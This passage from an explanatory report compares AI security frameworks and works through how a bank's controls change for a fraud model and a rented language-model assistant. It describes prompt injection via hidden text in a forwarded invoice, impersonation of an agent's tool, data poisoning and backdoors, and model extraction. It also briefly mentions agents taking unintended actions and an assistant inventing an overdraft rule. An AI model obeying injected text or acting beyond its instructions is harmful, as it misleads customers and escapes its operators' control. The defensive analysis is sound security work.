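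The draft is unfinished. Each row of the table cites other publications that might help, but the same entry on supply chains appears in almost every row of the Secure column, even beside the outcome that the organisation understands its own mission. NIST asked readers to suggest better references and to comment on whether the three activities should share a table.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) mentions more than 1,400 comments from readers. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the themes of a January meeting, including the need for consistent terms, more specific guidance and worked examples. Participants also discussed how stable the profile would be over time. Stability is difficult because a bank may take a year to adopt a framework, while NIST would like to keep up with a field that changes faster. NIST held three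 more working sessions in April and May. In mid-November 2026 the project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", so the preliminary draft of December 2025 remains the version to consult. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which will give more detail on how to achieve such outcomes.

### MITRE's and OWASP's lists of attacks

Neither document describes attacks in much detail. For those details, both refer readers to MITRE and to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of common website flaws.

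MITRE's ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, the counterpart to its ATT&CK knowledge base for company networks. It arranges attackers' tactics and techniques in a matrix and includes case studies, such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot and the mislabelled ransomware on VirusTotal. A bank's testers can work through the matrix and try each technique that applies to the bank's fraud model.

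*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, so it covers agents and newer threats poorly. That is fair, but the reliance on documented attacks is also a reason to trust ATLAS, because attacks that people have carried out are a better guide to what to fix first than attacks that somebody has imagined. The report also objects that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls. MITRE can't oblige anyone to adopt a control, but ATLAS does have a list of mitigations, and both ETSI and NIST cite it.

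OWASP publishes two lists of AI security risks. Its Top 10 for language-model applications includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, weaknesses in the supply chain, and software that uses a model's output without proper checks. Its Top 10 for agents covers risks that arise when a model has tools and memory. For example, an attacker might change the agent's goal, trick it into misusing a tool, or plant false information in its memory that affects later tasks.

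A development team can read either list in an afternoon and write tests from it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this but find the lists too narrow and hard to turn into controls. OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a much longer and more detailed guide that ETSI cites for ten of its 13 principles.

### Cisco's framework and its table of rivals

Cisco's December 2025 framework is mainly a classification of attacks. It lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 subtechniques. Cisco doesn't try to list the procedures below these, meaning the exact tools and steps, because they change too fast.

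One objective is impersonation, and one of its subtechniques is posing as a trusted agent or tool. Suppose the bank's agent looks up accounts with a tool called "database_query". An attacker registers a second tool with the same name and a higher priority. When the agent calls "database_query", the attacker receives the query and can alter the answer. A tester who reads this entry knows quite precisely what to try. Cisco also lists 22 types of threat to the AI supply chain, which includes files that a company downloads, and 14 types of threat to the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools.

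Unlike most security frameworks, Cisco's also classifies harmful content, in 25 categories that range from malware to unauthorised medical advice. Chang and colleagues argue that attackers combine security attacks with harmful content, for example by using prompt injection to make a model produce hate speech. They define AI security itself more narrowly, in terms of unauthorised use, availability, integrity, and accountability for what a system does.

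Near the start of their report they rate several frameworks on seven dimensions:

| Framework | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP's lists | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Guidelines from AI companies | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Cisco made this comparison, chose its seven dimensions and gave its own framework full marks. Four of the dimensions (content safety, coverage of the whole life cycle, multiple agents, and media other than text) are also design principles of that framework, so the ratings mostly show how closely the other frameworks resemble Cisco's. The comparison has no row for evidence from real attacks, where ATLAS would do well. It also has none for specific controls, where Cisco's first release would lose marks, since Chang and colleagues concede that it doesn't comprehensively match controls to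 objectives. ETSI's standard is missing from the comparison.

Cisco wants its framework to serve as a common language for reporting incidents, but the report numbers its objectives inconsistently. Objective 2 is data theft and objective 5 is "system manipulation" in the main text, but they are "jailbreak" and "persistence" in the appendix. Two companies that exchanged incident reports by number could therefore misunderstand each other. Cisco keeps a current version of the list online, which is safer to use.

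### Management standards and control lists

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for managing AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, and organizations can be certified against either. Its main addition is an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society. Security is only one of the topics it covers, so certification is weak evidence that an organization's models would resist an attacker.

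ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and on ways to detect and reduce them. It was still a draft in 2025, when ISO and IEC put it to national standards bodies for a vote. Because it sets no requirements, an organisation can't be certified as following it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. It has 243 controls in 18 areas and is the closest AI equivalent of SP 800-53. Its particular contribution is to indicate which company should handle each control when several companies supply parts of an AI system. For example, a bank's chat assistant may run on one company's servers, use a second company's model and reach customers through a third company's application.

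Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and extended it to agents in 2025. Google mostly advises companies to apply their existing security practices to AI, for instance by including AI systems in their current monitoring, and then to adapt those practices to threats such as data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. In 2024 Google helped found the Coalition for Secure AI to develop shared guidance and open-source tools. Its members also include Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cisco. All five companies still publish their own methods.

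| Name | Publisher | Kind of document | Version and date | Intended user | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Requirements | V2.1.1, December 2025 | Developers, operators, data custodians | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | Profile of the Cybersecurity Framework | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Organisations that build AI, use it or face attackers who do | Voluntary |
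| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Management standard | First edition, 2023 | Organisations that build, supply or use AI | Voluntary, with certification |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Guidance on threats | Draft, 2025 | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Knowledge base of attacks | Online, updated regularly | Security teams and testers | Voluntary |
| Top 10 for language-model applications | OWASP | List of risks | 2025 edition | Developers and testers | Voluntary |
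| Top 10 for agentic applications | OWASP | List of risks | December 2025 | Developers and testers of agents | Voluntary |
| SAIF | Google | Company framework | 2023, extended in 2025 | Security teams | Voluntary |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Control catalogue | 2025 | Cloud and AI suppliers, and their customers | Voluntary |
| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco | Classification of attacks and harmful content | December 2025 | Security teams and testers | Voluntary |

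### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike these documents, the EU's AI Act (2024) is law. Its Article 15, which names attacks on models, applies to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants or assessing who can repay a loan, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. The provider must keep the system at an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, it must take measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against biased outputs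 feeding back into the training. One article of the law therefore covers attacks, errors and a form of bias, much as the broad view of AI security would.

The Act classifies systems as "high-risk" based on the risk they pose to people, not on how attractive they are to attackers. It lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 therefore covers the bank's loan model but probably not its fraud model, even though thieves try to fool the fraud model every day.

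An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, a large company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The article does not specify which measures are appropriate. In EU product law, technical standards usually define such measures. If the European Commission formally recognises a standard as matching a legal duty, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the duty. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the delay became one of the Commission's main arguments for postponing the duties. In 2025 they were still drafting the cybersecurity standard,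 prEN 18282.

ETSI finished its standard sooner, and notes that the developers and operators it describes can be "providers" and "deployers" under the Act. But the Estonian catalogue doesn't link the standard to any EU law, so the standard apparently doesn't carry that presumption of conformity. A company that follows it will have evidence that it took care, but will still have to show that its measures satisfy Article 15.

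Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. This mostly concerns a few large companies and the theft of their model weights. Ordinary security law also applies to AI systems. As Chang and colleagues point out, the EU's NIS2 directive covers risk management and incident reporting for organisations it classes as essential or important, and a hospital can't exclude a system from these duties because it contains a model.

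Chang and colleagues also suggest that the law against hacking covers some attacks on models. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, obliges its members to criminalise illegal access to computers, interference with data and interference with systems. Chang and colleagues say that hijacking a model's goals can involve all three offences. That seems plausible for an email that makes an assistant leak files. It is less obvious for a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, because the system's owner invited him to submit the document, and a court might have trouble identifying any illegal access.

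### Voluntary documents in the United States

NIST cannot require companies to follow its profile. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, says the profile is voluntary for most organisations, like the Cybersecurity Framework on which it is based. She adds that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow such documents as more secure, so there is some commercial pressure to adopt them.

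Companies could also come under legal pressure to follow the profile. When a company loses customers' data, a court or regulator may ask whether its security was reasonable, and a published framework is a convenient standard for judging that. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that the profile could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The prediction comes from lawyers who advise companies on such matters, and it concerns a preliminary draft. The draft would also be awkward to use as a legal test, because NIST calls its priorities subjective and expects organisations to change them to suit their needs. A plaintiff would have a stronger case against a bank that had ignored the finished Cybersecurity Framework than against one that had ignored this draft.

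In 2025 California passed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Developers must follow the practices they publish, but they can choose which framework to use.

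## Which security controls change when a system contains a model?

Suppose a bank runs two AI systems. A fraud model scores every card payment, and the bank's engineers retrain it every three months. A customer assistant answers questions in the bank's app, using a language model rented from a supplier. The assistant can read messages that customers send or forward to the bank and can look up accounts.

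The bank already has a security programme for ordinary software, and its staff have to decide which parts to change. Here, a control is unchanged if they can follow the same procedure as for other software, extended if the procedure still works but has to cover more things or be used to answer a different question, and new if nothing in the old programme served the same purpose.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

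NIST's overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, are the best evidence on this question, because NIST has to write down what AI changes for each numbered control. NIST began the project with a concept paper in August 2025. MeriTalk reports that NIST considers AI systems "predominantly software" but with different security risks. The overlays, which are voluntary, therefore assume that an organisation already has basic safeguards such as access control and incident response.

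NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The fraud model is predictive AI, for which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit decisions as an example. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes the generative use case as employees using a model for internal work, such as writing summaries, which leaves out an assistant for customers. The single-agent overlay probably fits the assistant better, since the assistant uses tools.

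Only the predictive overlay has actual controls so far. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of it in January, with 11 controls worked out as examples and 48 more listed as candidates. All 59 come from the existing catalogue. For each worked example, NIST marks whether AI changes the requirement, a value the organisation fills in, or only the discussion that explains the control. NIST changes none of the 11 requirements. It suggests a value only for vulnerability scanning and adds discussion to all 11 controls.

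Six of the 11 controls are outside the "moderate" baseline, the ready-made set that NIST assumes the organisation already uses. An organisation that followed the outline would therefore mostly be adopting more controls from the existing catalogue. This supports Pillitteri and Vassilev's claim that controls for AI will "largely be similar" to those for any software.

A control can keep its number but require very different work when a system contains a model. SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration, is meant to stop information from leaving a system without permission. A bank usually does this by inspecting outgoing traffic for customer records or unusually large transfers. NIST applies the same control to information that leaks through a model's ordinary answers. For example, a shop could copy the bank's fraud model by sending payments and recording the scores. The bank's traffic inspection would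 not detect this because no file is transferred. NIST also extends a denial-of-service control to cover altered inputs that make a model perform worse and retraining that uses up the bank's own computing power.

NIST says the outline is also incomplete. It had hoped to publish a first draft in late 2025, but in the outline it moved the date to the end of June 2026. By early December 2026, the project's page listed no overlay beyond the January outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. For now, the overlays provide some evidence about the bank's fraud model and very little about its assistant.

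### Adding data, weights and prompts to the inventory

An ordinary inventory lists the bank's computers and programs, with a version and an owner for each. It also has to include the servers that run the fraud model, but two systems with identical entries could still treat payments differently. The two-weight model from earlier sections holds foreign payments above £300 when its weights are 0.1 and 0.2 and its threshold is 0.5. If somebody raises the threshold to 0.6 in a settings file, that limit rises to £400, although the code and the weights haven't changed.

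NIST deals with this under CM-02, Baseline Configuration, the approved record of how a system is set up. It adds machine-learning libraries, the model's architecture, its settings, and the configuration of the data and of the programs that prepare them. For the fraud model, the bank might record:

- a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file
- the sources and dates of the training data
- the version of the training code
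- the threshold for holding a payment
- the name of the person who approved the model

The bank doesn't have the assistant's weights, but it can record the model name and version number the supplier uses, the system prompt, the tools the assistant may use, and the document collections it searches. If the supplier sometimes updates the model without changing its name, the bank should ask for a fixed version, or at least for notice of each update.

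The system prompt is easy to leave out of change control because it looks like ordinary writing. Suppose someone in a bank's customer service team adds the sentence "Try to solve the problem without passing the customer to a colleague." The assistant may then stop referring suspected scams to the fraud team, even though no programmer has changed the code. The bank can prevent this by storing prompts with its code, where every edit leaves a record and needs a second person's approval.

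According to ExecutiveGov, the report from NIST's workshop on AI incidents stresses detailed records of models, data sources, agents, infrastructure, identities and dependencies on other companies. A well-run bank already records the last three, so it would extend this control by adding models, data sources and agents.

### Access for people, programs and agents

The weights file needs the same protection as any valuable file. Only a few people should be allowed to read it, and fewer should be allowed to replace it. Under AC-06, Least Privilege, each person or program gets only the access its job requires. NIST keeps that rule for AI and suggests separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model. If the bank's training program and live scoring service shared an account, an intruder who took over the scoring service could also alter the training data. With separate accounts,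 the scoring service can read the weights but can't change them or open the training data.

Access control for the assistant needs more thought. Suppose its developers give it one account that can open any customer's records, and instruct it in the system prompt to discuss only the records of the customer who is asking. A customer forwards an invoice and asks whether it is genuine. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to look up someone else's account. The assistant has permission to open that account, so access control allows the request.

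A programmer can close this gap with ordinary code. The lookup tool takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any account number in the model's output. The assistant can then reach only data that both it and the customer are allowed to see, so hidden text in an invoice can't make it open a stranger's account. The hidden text may still make the assistant tell the customer that a fake invoice is genuine. Access control can't prevent that, because answering questions about invoices is the assistant's job.

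Many companies want to go further and treat agents somewhat like employees. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, summarised responses to a NIST request for advice on securing agents. A large group of respondents, including the identity company Okta, wanted each agent to have its own credentials and narrow permissions that the organisation using it could revoke within moments. The telecoms company Ericsson compared agents to "new insiders". Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that at least one fixed rule should be enforced outside the model, as in the bank's lookup tool.

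Okta sells identity management products, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The practical argument still holds, because a bank whose agents share one credential can't cut off a misbehaving agent without stopping the rest. Organisations have given programs their own accounts for decades, so giving accounts to agents extends an existing control. The new risk is that text written by a stranger can redirect the agent using the account.

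### Suppliers and bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a library, an organization can search these lists for the programs that contain that library. A bill of materials for AI adds the models and datasets that went into a system. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for models and datasets.

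A list of a system's components is harder to use for models, because many models are fine-tuned from other models. When programmers copy a library into ten programs, the ten copies are usually identical, and a scanner can recognise them by their fingerprint. Suppose one company publishes a language model, a second fine-tunes it for finance, and a bank fine-tunes the result on its own letters. Each round of training changes the weights, so each model's file has a different fingerprint. If researchers later find a backdoor in the original model, searching for that model's fingerprint won't find the bank's version, even though the backdoor may have survived in it. The bank therefore needs a record that its model was derived from the original.

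A dataset entry in a bill of materials, such as "public web pages, collected in 2025", may be accurate and still nearly useless, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The bill of materials helps the bank find affected models after someone has identified bad data, but it isn't evidence that the data are clean. NIST lists two existing controls, Provenance and Component Authenticity, as candidates for the predictive overlay, but hasn't yet drafted advice on how to adapt either.

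The bank can write the list for its fraud model itself, because its engineers chose the data. For the assistant, the bank depends on the supplier, and companies that sell language models rarely disclose all their training data. The bank then has to rely largely on its contract. ExecutiveGov reports from the workshop that vendors may hold the technical records and be the only ones able to repair a model. Participants called for audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. Banks already put such terms in contracts with software suppliers, so this control is also an extension of an existing one.

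### Why CVE entries and CVSS scores fit models poorly

CVE is the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, so that people can refer to it unambiguously. An entry names the product and usually the affected versions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A bank typically runs a scanner that compares its software with the catalogue, and its staff start with the highest-scoring flaws.

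Routine vulnerability scanning still works for the libraries and servers around a model. NIST keeps it under control RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, and proposes scanning when a system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

CVE entries are less suited to weaknesses in the model itself, because they are most useful when there is a faulty version and a corrected one. If a thief finds payments that a bank's fraud model misjudges, the bank can retrain the model, but the new version will misjudge other payments. A public entry would also help no one, because only the bank uses the model. Prompt injection, by contrast, affects every current language model to some degree, so a separate entry for each product would add little. EchoLeak, the leak in Microsoft's Copilot, suited the catalogue better because it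 involved gaps in a particular product, which Microsoft could close.

CVSS has trouble with models because it measures harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Version 3.1, which many organisations still use, applies this formula when the harm stays within the flawed component:

score = 8.22 × V × X × P × U + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The factors V, X, P and U describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. They cover where the attack can come from, how complicated it is, what privileges it takes, and whether another person has to do something. This part of the score is about 3.89 for the flaws that are easiest to exploit. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The assessor rounds the result up to one decimal place, and the score is 0 if nothing is lost.

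The thief who gets payments past the fraud model has read no secrets and the model is still running, so C and A are 0. If the attack is as easy as possible, the score then depends entirely on integrity. One assessor might give a score of 0 because nobody altered the payments or the weights. Another might treat the wrong judgement as a small loss of integrity, which gives 3.89 + 6.42 × 0.22, or 5.3 after rounding. A third might call it a high loss, because the bank relies on that judgement to stop fraud, and give 7.5. The bank would ignore this weakness if it scored 0 and probably hurry to fix it if it scored 7.5.

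Assessors also disagree about ordinary flaws. EchoLeak received 9.3 in one official record and 7.5 in another, possibly because the assessors judged its harm differently. The CVSS formula gives 7.5 for an easy attack with a high loss of confidentiality and no other harm. A variant of the formula gives 9.3 if the assessor decides that the harm spread to another component and that the attacker could also alter some data. Version 4.0 of CVSS replaced the formula in 2023, but it still rates harm mainly by the same three properties.

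The score also doesn't record how often an attack works, which matters a great deal for a language model. A bank could keep its own register of model weaknesses instead. One entry might read: "Hidden text in a forwarded invoice makes the assistant say the invoice is genuine. The attack worked in 6 of 50 attempts on the March version. The lookup tool limits access to the customer's own account. Staff will test again when the supplier changes the model." Staff would close an ordinary entry after installing a patch, but they might keep this one open for as long as the bank uses the assistant and update the success rate after each test.

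In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, calls CVE a good but imperfect reference point for reports about agents that misbehave. Current reports often lack even the basic facts of a CVE entry. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Without those details, a bank reading a disclosure can't tell whether its own assistant uses the same model.

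So vulnerability handling splits in two. For the surrounding software it is unchanged, and for weaknesses in the model the bank needs something new.

### Testing before release

The bank still needs its ordinary tests, which check that the payment interface rejects malformed requests and that the lookup tool refuses to open another customer's account. NIST adds advice about models to SA-15(01), Quality Metrics. An organisation sets measures of acceptable quality, which can include resilience against known attacks, and is not expected to deploy a model that fails to meet them.

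NIST leaves each organisation to set its own limits on a model's failures. A bank, for example, might decide that its fraud model may miss at most 20% of fraud and hold at most two honest payments in a thousand. It might also limit how many fraudulent payments a tester can get past the model by changing details a real thief could change, such as the amount and the time of day. The bank should set these limits before it sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved.

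The tests also need enough examples. If the true miss rate is p and the bank tests n frauds, the measured rate will usually fall within about

2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the true one. With 3,200 known frauds and a miss rate of 20%, this is 1.4 percentage points, which is good enough for most decisions. But if only 160 of those frauds took place at market stalls, the margin for stalls is about 6 points. A model that really misses 25% of fraud at stalls could meet a 20% limit by luck. The bank can collect more examples from stalls, or require the measured rate to beat the limit by a safe distance.

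The bank shouldn't copy controls from the fraud model to the assistant. For example, in advice written only for predictive AI, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified" (SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands). That makes sense for a fraud model because a payment has a fixed set of fields, and a program can check that the amount is a number and the country is a real country. A customer's message to the assistant can contain any sentence, and the UK's NCSC warned against expecting SQL injection defences to work there.

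The bank therefore needs attack tests designed for the assistant, and it needs to repeat each attack because the assistant's answers vary. It can run these tests without the supplier's help, but it can't see how the supplier tested the model. NIST's advice on threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, is based on the assumption that the methods are consistent whether the organisation or an outside vendor trained the model. That seems optimistic for a rented language model. Release testing is extended, and much of what it covers for the assistant is new.

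### Approving a retrained model

CM-04, Impact Analyses, covers reviewing a change for risk. NIST expands it to include the data pipeline, the machine-learning libraries and the model's behaviour, so the reviewer has to compare the old and new models on the same payments.

When a bank replaces a fraud-detection model, it should give the reviewer a list of the decisions that changed, because two models with the same total can miss different frauds. Suppose the old and new models each miss 640 of the 3,200 test frauds. The new model may catch 90 frauds that the old one missed and miss 90 that the old one caught. If 60 of the newly missed frauds took place at one chain of shops, somebody should find out why before a manager approves the new model. The chain may have changed its card terminals, or a thief may have used its shops to poison the training data.

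A person can review a retrained model every three months but not every night. If a bank retrained its model daily, it would have to set limits in advance, let a program approve any model that stayed within them, and alert a person when one didn't. A patient thief could then try to shift the model's behavior a little each day without crossing a limit. To catch that, the program should also compare each new model with one from several months earlier.

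For the assistant, the approval control extends to other kinds of change: a new version from the supplier, an edited system prompt, or an additional tool. A new tool probably deserves the most attention. While the assistant can only look up accounts, hidden text in an invoice can lead to a wrong answer. If the bank lets it make payments, the same text could cause it to move money.

### Logging what the model received

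According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's workshop said that the usual monitoring of networks, computers and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Suppose a customer complains that the bank's assistant told him an invoice was genuine, and that he then paid £4,000 to a thief. The bank's ordinary logs show that he signed in, that the assistant opened three messages and one account, and that it replied, all of which was permitted.

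To find the cause, the bank needs the whole prompt (including the invoice text), the reply, the tool calls, and the versions of the model and system prompt. For the fraud model, it needs the score, the threshold, the model version, and the feature values at the time of scoring. If the bank recalculates the features a week later, data that arrived in the meantime may change the score.

Workshop participants also wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens between a request to an agent and the agent's action. Some language models write out reasoning before they answer, and a log could include it. This text may not reflect what produced the action, so it is weaker evidence than a record that the assistant opened a particular account at 10:02.

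The bank's alarms also use logs. Under SI-04(02), NIST wants automated tools to identify poisoning and evasion attempts, as well as unusual activity that could mean somebody is collecting information about the model. NIST doesn't explain how a tool would recognise evasion, which works because a fraudulent payment looks legitimate.

Fuller logs help investigators but put more sensitive information at risk. MeriTalk reports that participants saw this tension in keeping prompts, outputs and tool records. Storage costs little, since a million conversations a day at 16 kilobytes each take up only 16 gigabytes. But the conversations contain what customers have written about their debts, illnesses and divorces, which makes the log valuable to a thief. The bank might keep the full text for 30 days, open it only to a few investigators, and keep the tool records for longer. The text would then be gone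 if a scam came to light after six weeks. A longer period would help investigators but expose more customers if the log leaked.

NIST may add advice on this to SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. The control is extended because the bank already decides what to record and for how long, and the prompts make that decision harder.

### When an agent is part of the incident

NIST last revised SP 800-61, its guide to incident response, in April 2025 (NIST, *Incident Response*). Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that this revision doesn't assume that defenders have adopted AI. In November, NIST published IR 8621, the report on its May workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating SP 800-61 among the main tasks that follow from the workshop.

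ExecutiveGov reports a warning from the workshop that disconnecting the affected machine, a standard first step, may not be enough for an agent, which can reach many tools and connected services. If the bank disconnects the server on which its assistant is misbehaving, another server may still be running a second copy, which will read the same hostile invoice. Requests the assistant has already sent to other systems may still be waiting there, and those systems will carry them out because the assistant's credentials are still valid. The bank therefore also has to withdraw the credentials, cancel the waiting requests and remove the invoice. It can do this quickly only if its inventory lists everything the assistant can reach.

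Workshop participants also said that incidents are hard to reproduce. If the assistant vouches for the invoice in only 12% of attempts, an investigator has to run the test many times with the complete prompt and the same model version.

NIST is considering two parts for the revised guide, according to MeriTalk. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a similar split in *AI Incident Management*, between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject that causes harm. A hijacked assistant would belong in Part A, and an assistant that invents a rule about overdraft fees would belong in Part B. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

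*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target, from "control incidents", in which an AI system is the source. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. If hidden text in an invoice hijacked the bank's assistant, the agencies would count its actions as instructed by the attacker, so the prompt injection would not make this a control incident.

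The bank can keep its incident plan, with the same people on call and the same duty to notify customers, but it has to extend the steps for stopping an agent and for working out what happened.

### Finding a clean version

After an ordinary break-in, a bank works out when the intruder got in and restores a backup from before that date. This approach can miss a poisoned model, because nobody broke in and the model had already learned the wrong behavior before the first nightly backup was made.

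Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model on the first day of January, April, July and October, each time using the previous 24 months of payments. A thief starts planting payments in mid-February, and the bank discovers this in November. The April, July and October versions were trained on his payments. The January version was not, but it is ten months old and will miss newer kinds of fraud. To tell which versions are affected, the bank has to compare the date of the poisoning with the dates each version's training data covers, and an ordinary backup system doesn't record those dates.

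If investigators know the trigger, they can check each stored version by scoring the same payment with and without the trigger in its reference. In the earlier toy model, the two scores differ only if the version has the backdoor. If investigators don't know the trigger, the bank has to rely on its records of the data.

Restoring the January version is only a temporary fix, because the 24-month training window will include the thief's payments until two years after the last one. The engineers also have to remove those payments from the data and retrain from scratch or from the January weights, since a model that continues from the October weights may inherit the backdoor. Restoring and retraining are possible only if the bank has kept its old weights, training data, code and settings together.

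The bank can restore an earlier version of the assistant's system prompt, but it can't bring back an earlier model that the supplier has retired. If staff restore the customers' messages from a backup, they may also restore the hostile invoice, which the assistant will then read again.

So far, none of the 59 controls in NIST's outline comes from the catalogue's families on contingency planning or incident response, presumably because the moderate baseline already includes the basic ones. NIST's candidates do include Fail-Safe Procedures, which could cover the simple rules a bank falls back on when it switches off a model. Restoring files is unchanged when a system contains a model, but judging which version is clean extends existing practice and requires considerably more record-keeping.

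### Disposing of a model

When a bank retires an ordinary system, it wipes the disks, closes the accounts and cancels the credentials. It should do the same for a model, and delete any copies of the weights on test servers and in backups. If the bank fine-tuned the model through the supplier's service, it also needs the supplier to delete the fine-tuned version and the examples the bank uploaded.

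Unlike ordinary software, a model may memorise some of its training data, and deleting the data doesn't remove what the model has memorised. If a customer asks the bank to erase her records, staff can delete every row about her from the database and still have a fraud model that learned from her payments. A simple fraud model probably reveals little about any one person, but a language model fine-tuned on customers' letters might repeat parts of them.

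The most reliable remedy is to delete the model and train a new one without the data. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had developed from its users' photos. Retraining for every customer who asks would be expensive, so a bank might instead leave erased records out of the next scheduled retraining and delete older versions of the model after a fixed period. Unlearning costs less than retraining but can damage what the model learned from other data.

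Disposal also conflicts with recovery. The bank wants to keep old versions of a model in case it discovers poisoning, but it also wants to delete them because they may contain customers' data. In the example above, the bank would have needed a version more than ten months old. A bank could reasonably keep versions of the fraud model for two years and versions of a model fine-tuned on letters for a much shorter time.

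Pillitteri and Vassilev listed secure decommissioning among the needs the overlays should meet, but the January outline contains no control for it. Decommissioning a system that contains a model involves wiping files, as with any other software, and also dealing with what the model has learned from deleted data.

### The bank's controls

| Control | Ordinary practice | Fraud model | Customer assistant | Status |
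|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, passwords and network | Update, restrict and monitor them | The same | The same | Unchanged |
| Inventory | List hardware, programs and owners | Add weights, training data and threshold | Add model version, system prompt, tools and document collections | Extended |
| Access | Give people and programs only what they need | Separate accounts for training, scoring and monitoring | Own credentials, with lookups tied to the customer's login | Extended |
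| Suppliers | Keep a software bill of materials and set contract terms | Add data sources and any parent model | Add what the supplier discloses, and its duty to report incidents | Extended |
| Flaws in software | Scan for CVE entries and install patches | The same | The same | Unchanged |
| Weaknesses in the model | None | Register of attacks, success rates and outside limits | The same, with a new test whenever the supplier changes the model | New |
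| Testing before release | Check the program against its specification | Add error limits, results by group and evasion tests | Add repeated prompt-injection tests | Extended |
| Approval of changes | Review a description of the change | Review the decisions that differ between old and new models | Review new model versions, prompts and tools | Extended |
| Logging | Record sign-ins, access and errors | Add features, score, threshold and version | Add prompts, replies and tool calls, with a time limit | Extended |
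| Incident response | Isolate the affected machine and investigate | Add a check of recent training data | Also withdraw credentials and cancel waiting requests | Extended |
| Recovery | Restore a backup from before the break-in | Find a version trained before the poisoning, then clean the data | Restore prompts and settings, and remove hostile messages first | Extended |
| Disposal of files | Wipe disks and close accounts | The same, for every copy of the weights | The same, including the supplier's copies | Unchanged |
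| Disposal of what a model has learned | None | Leave erased records out of the next training | Delete or retrain any version fine-tuned on customers' letters | New |

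## How well do the AI-specific controls work?

Suppose a supplier tells the bank that its filter stopped 99% of the prompt injections in a test. Before buying it, the bank should ask who chose the injections. If they came from a published collection, the supplier may have trained the filter on very similar ones. A thief isn't limited to that collection, and he can write another email when one fails.

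Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wants. This rate can depend as much on how hard the attacker tries as on the defence.
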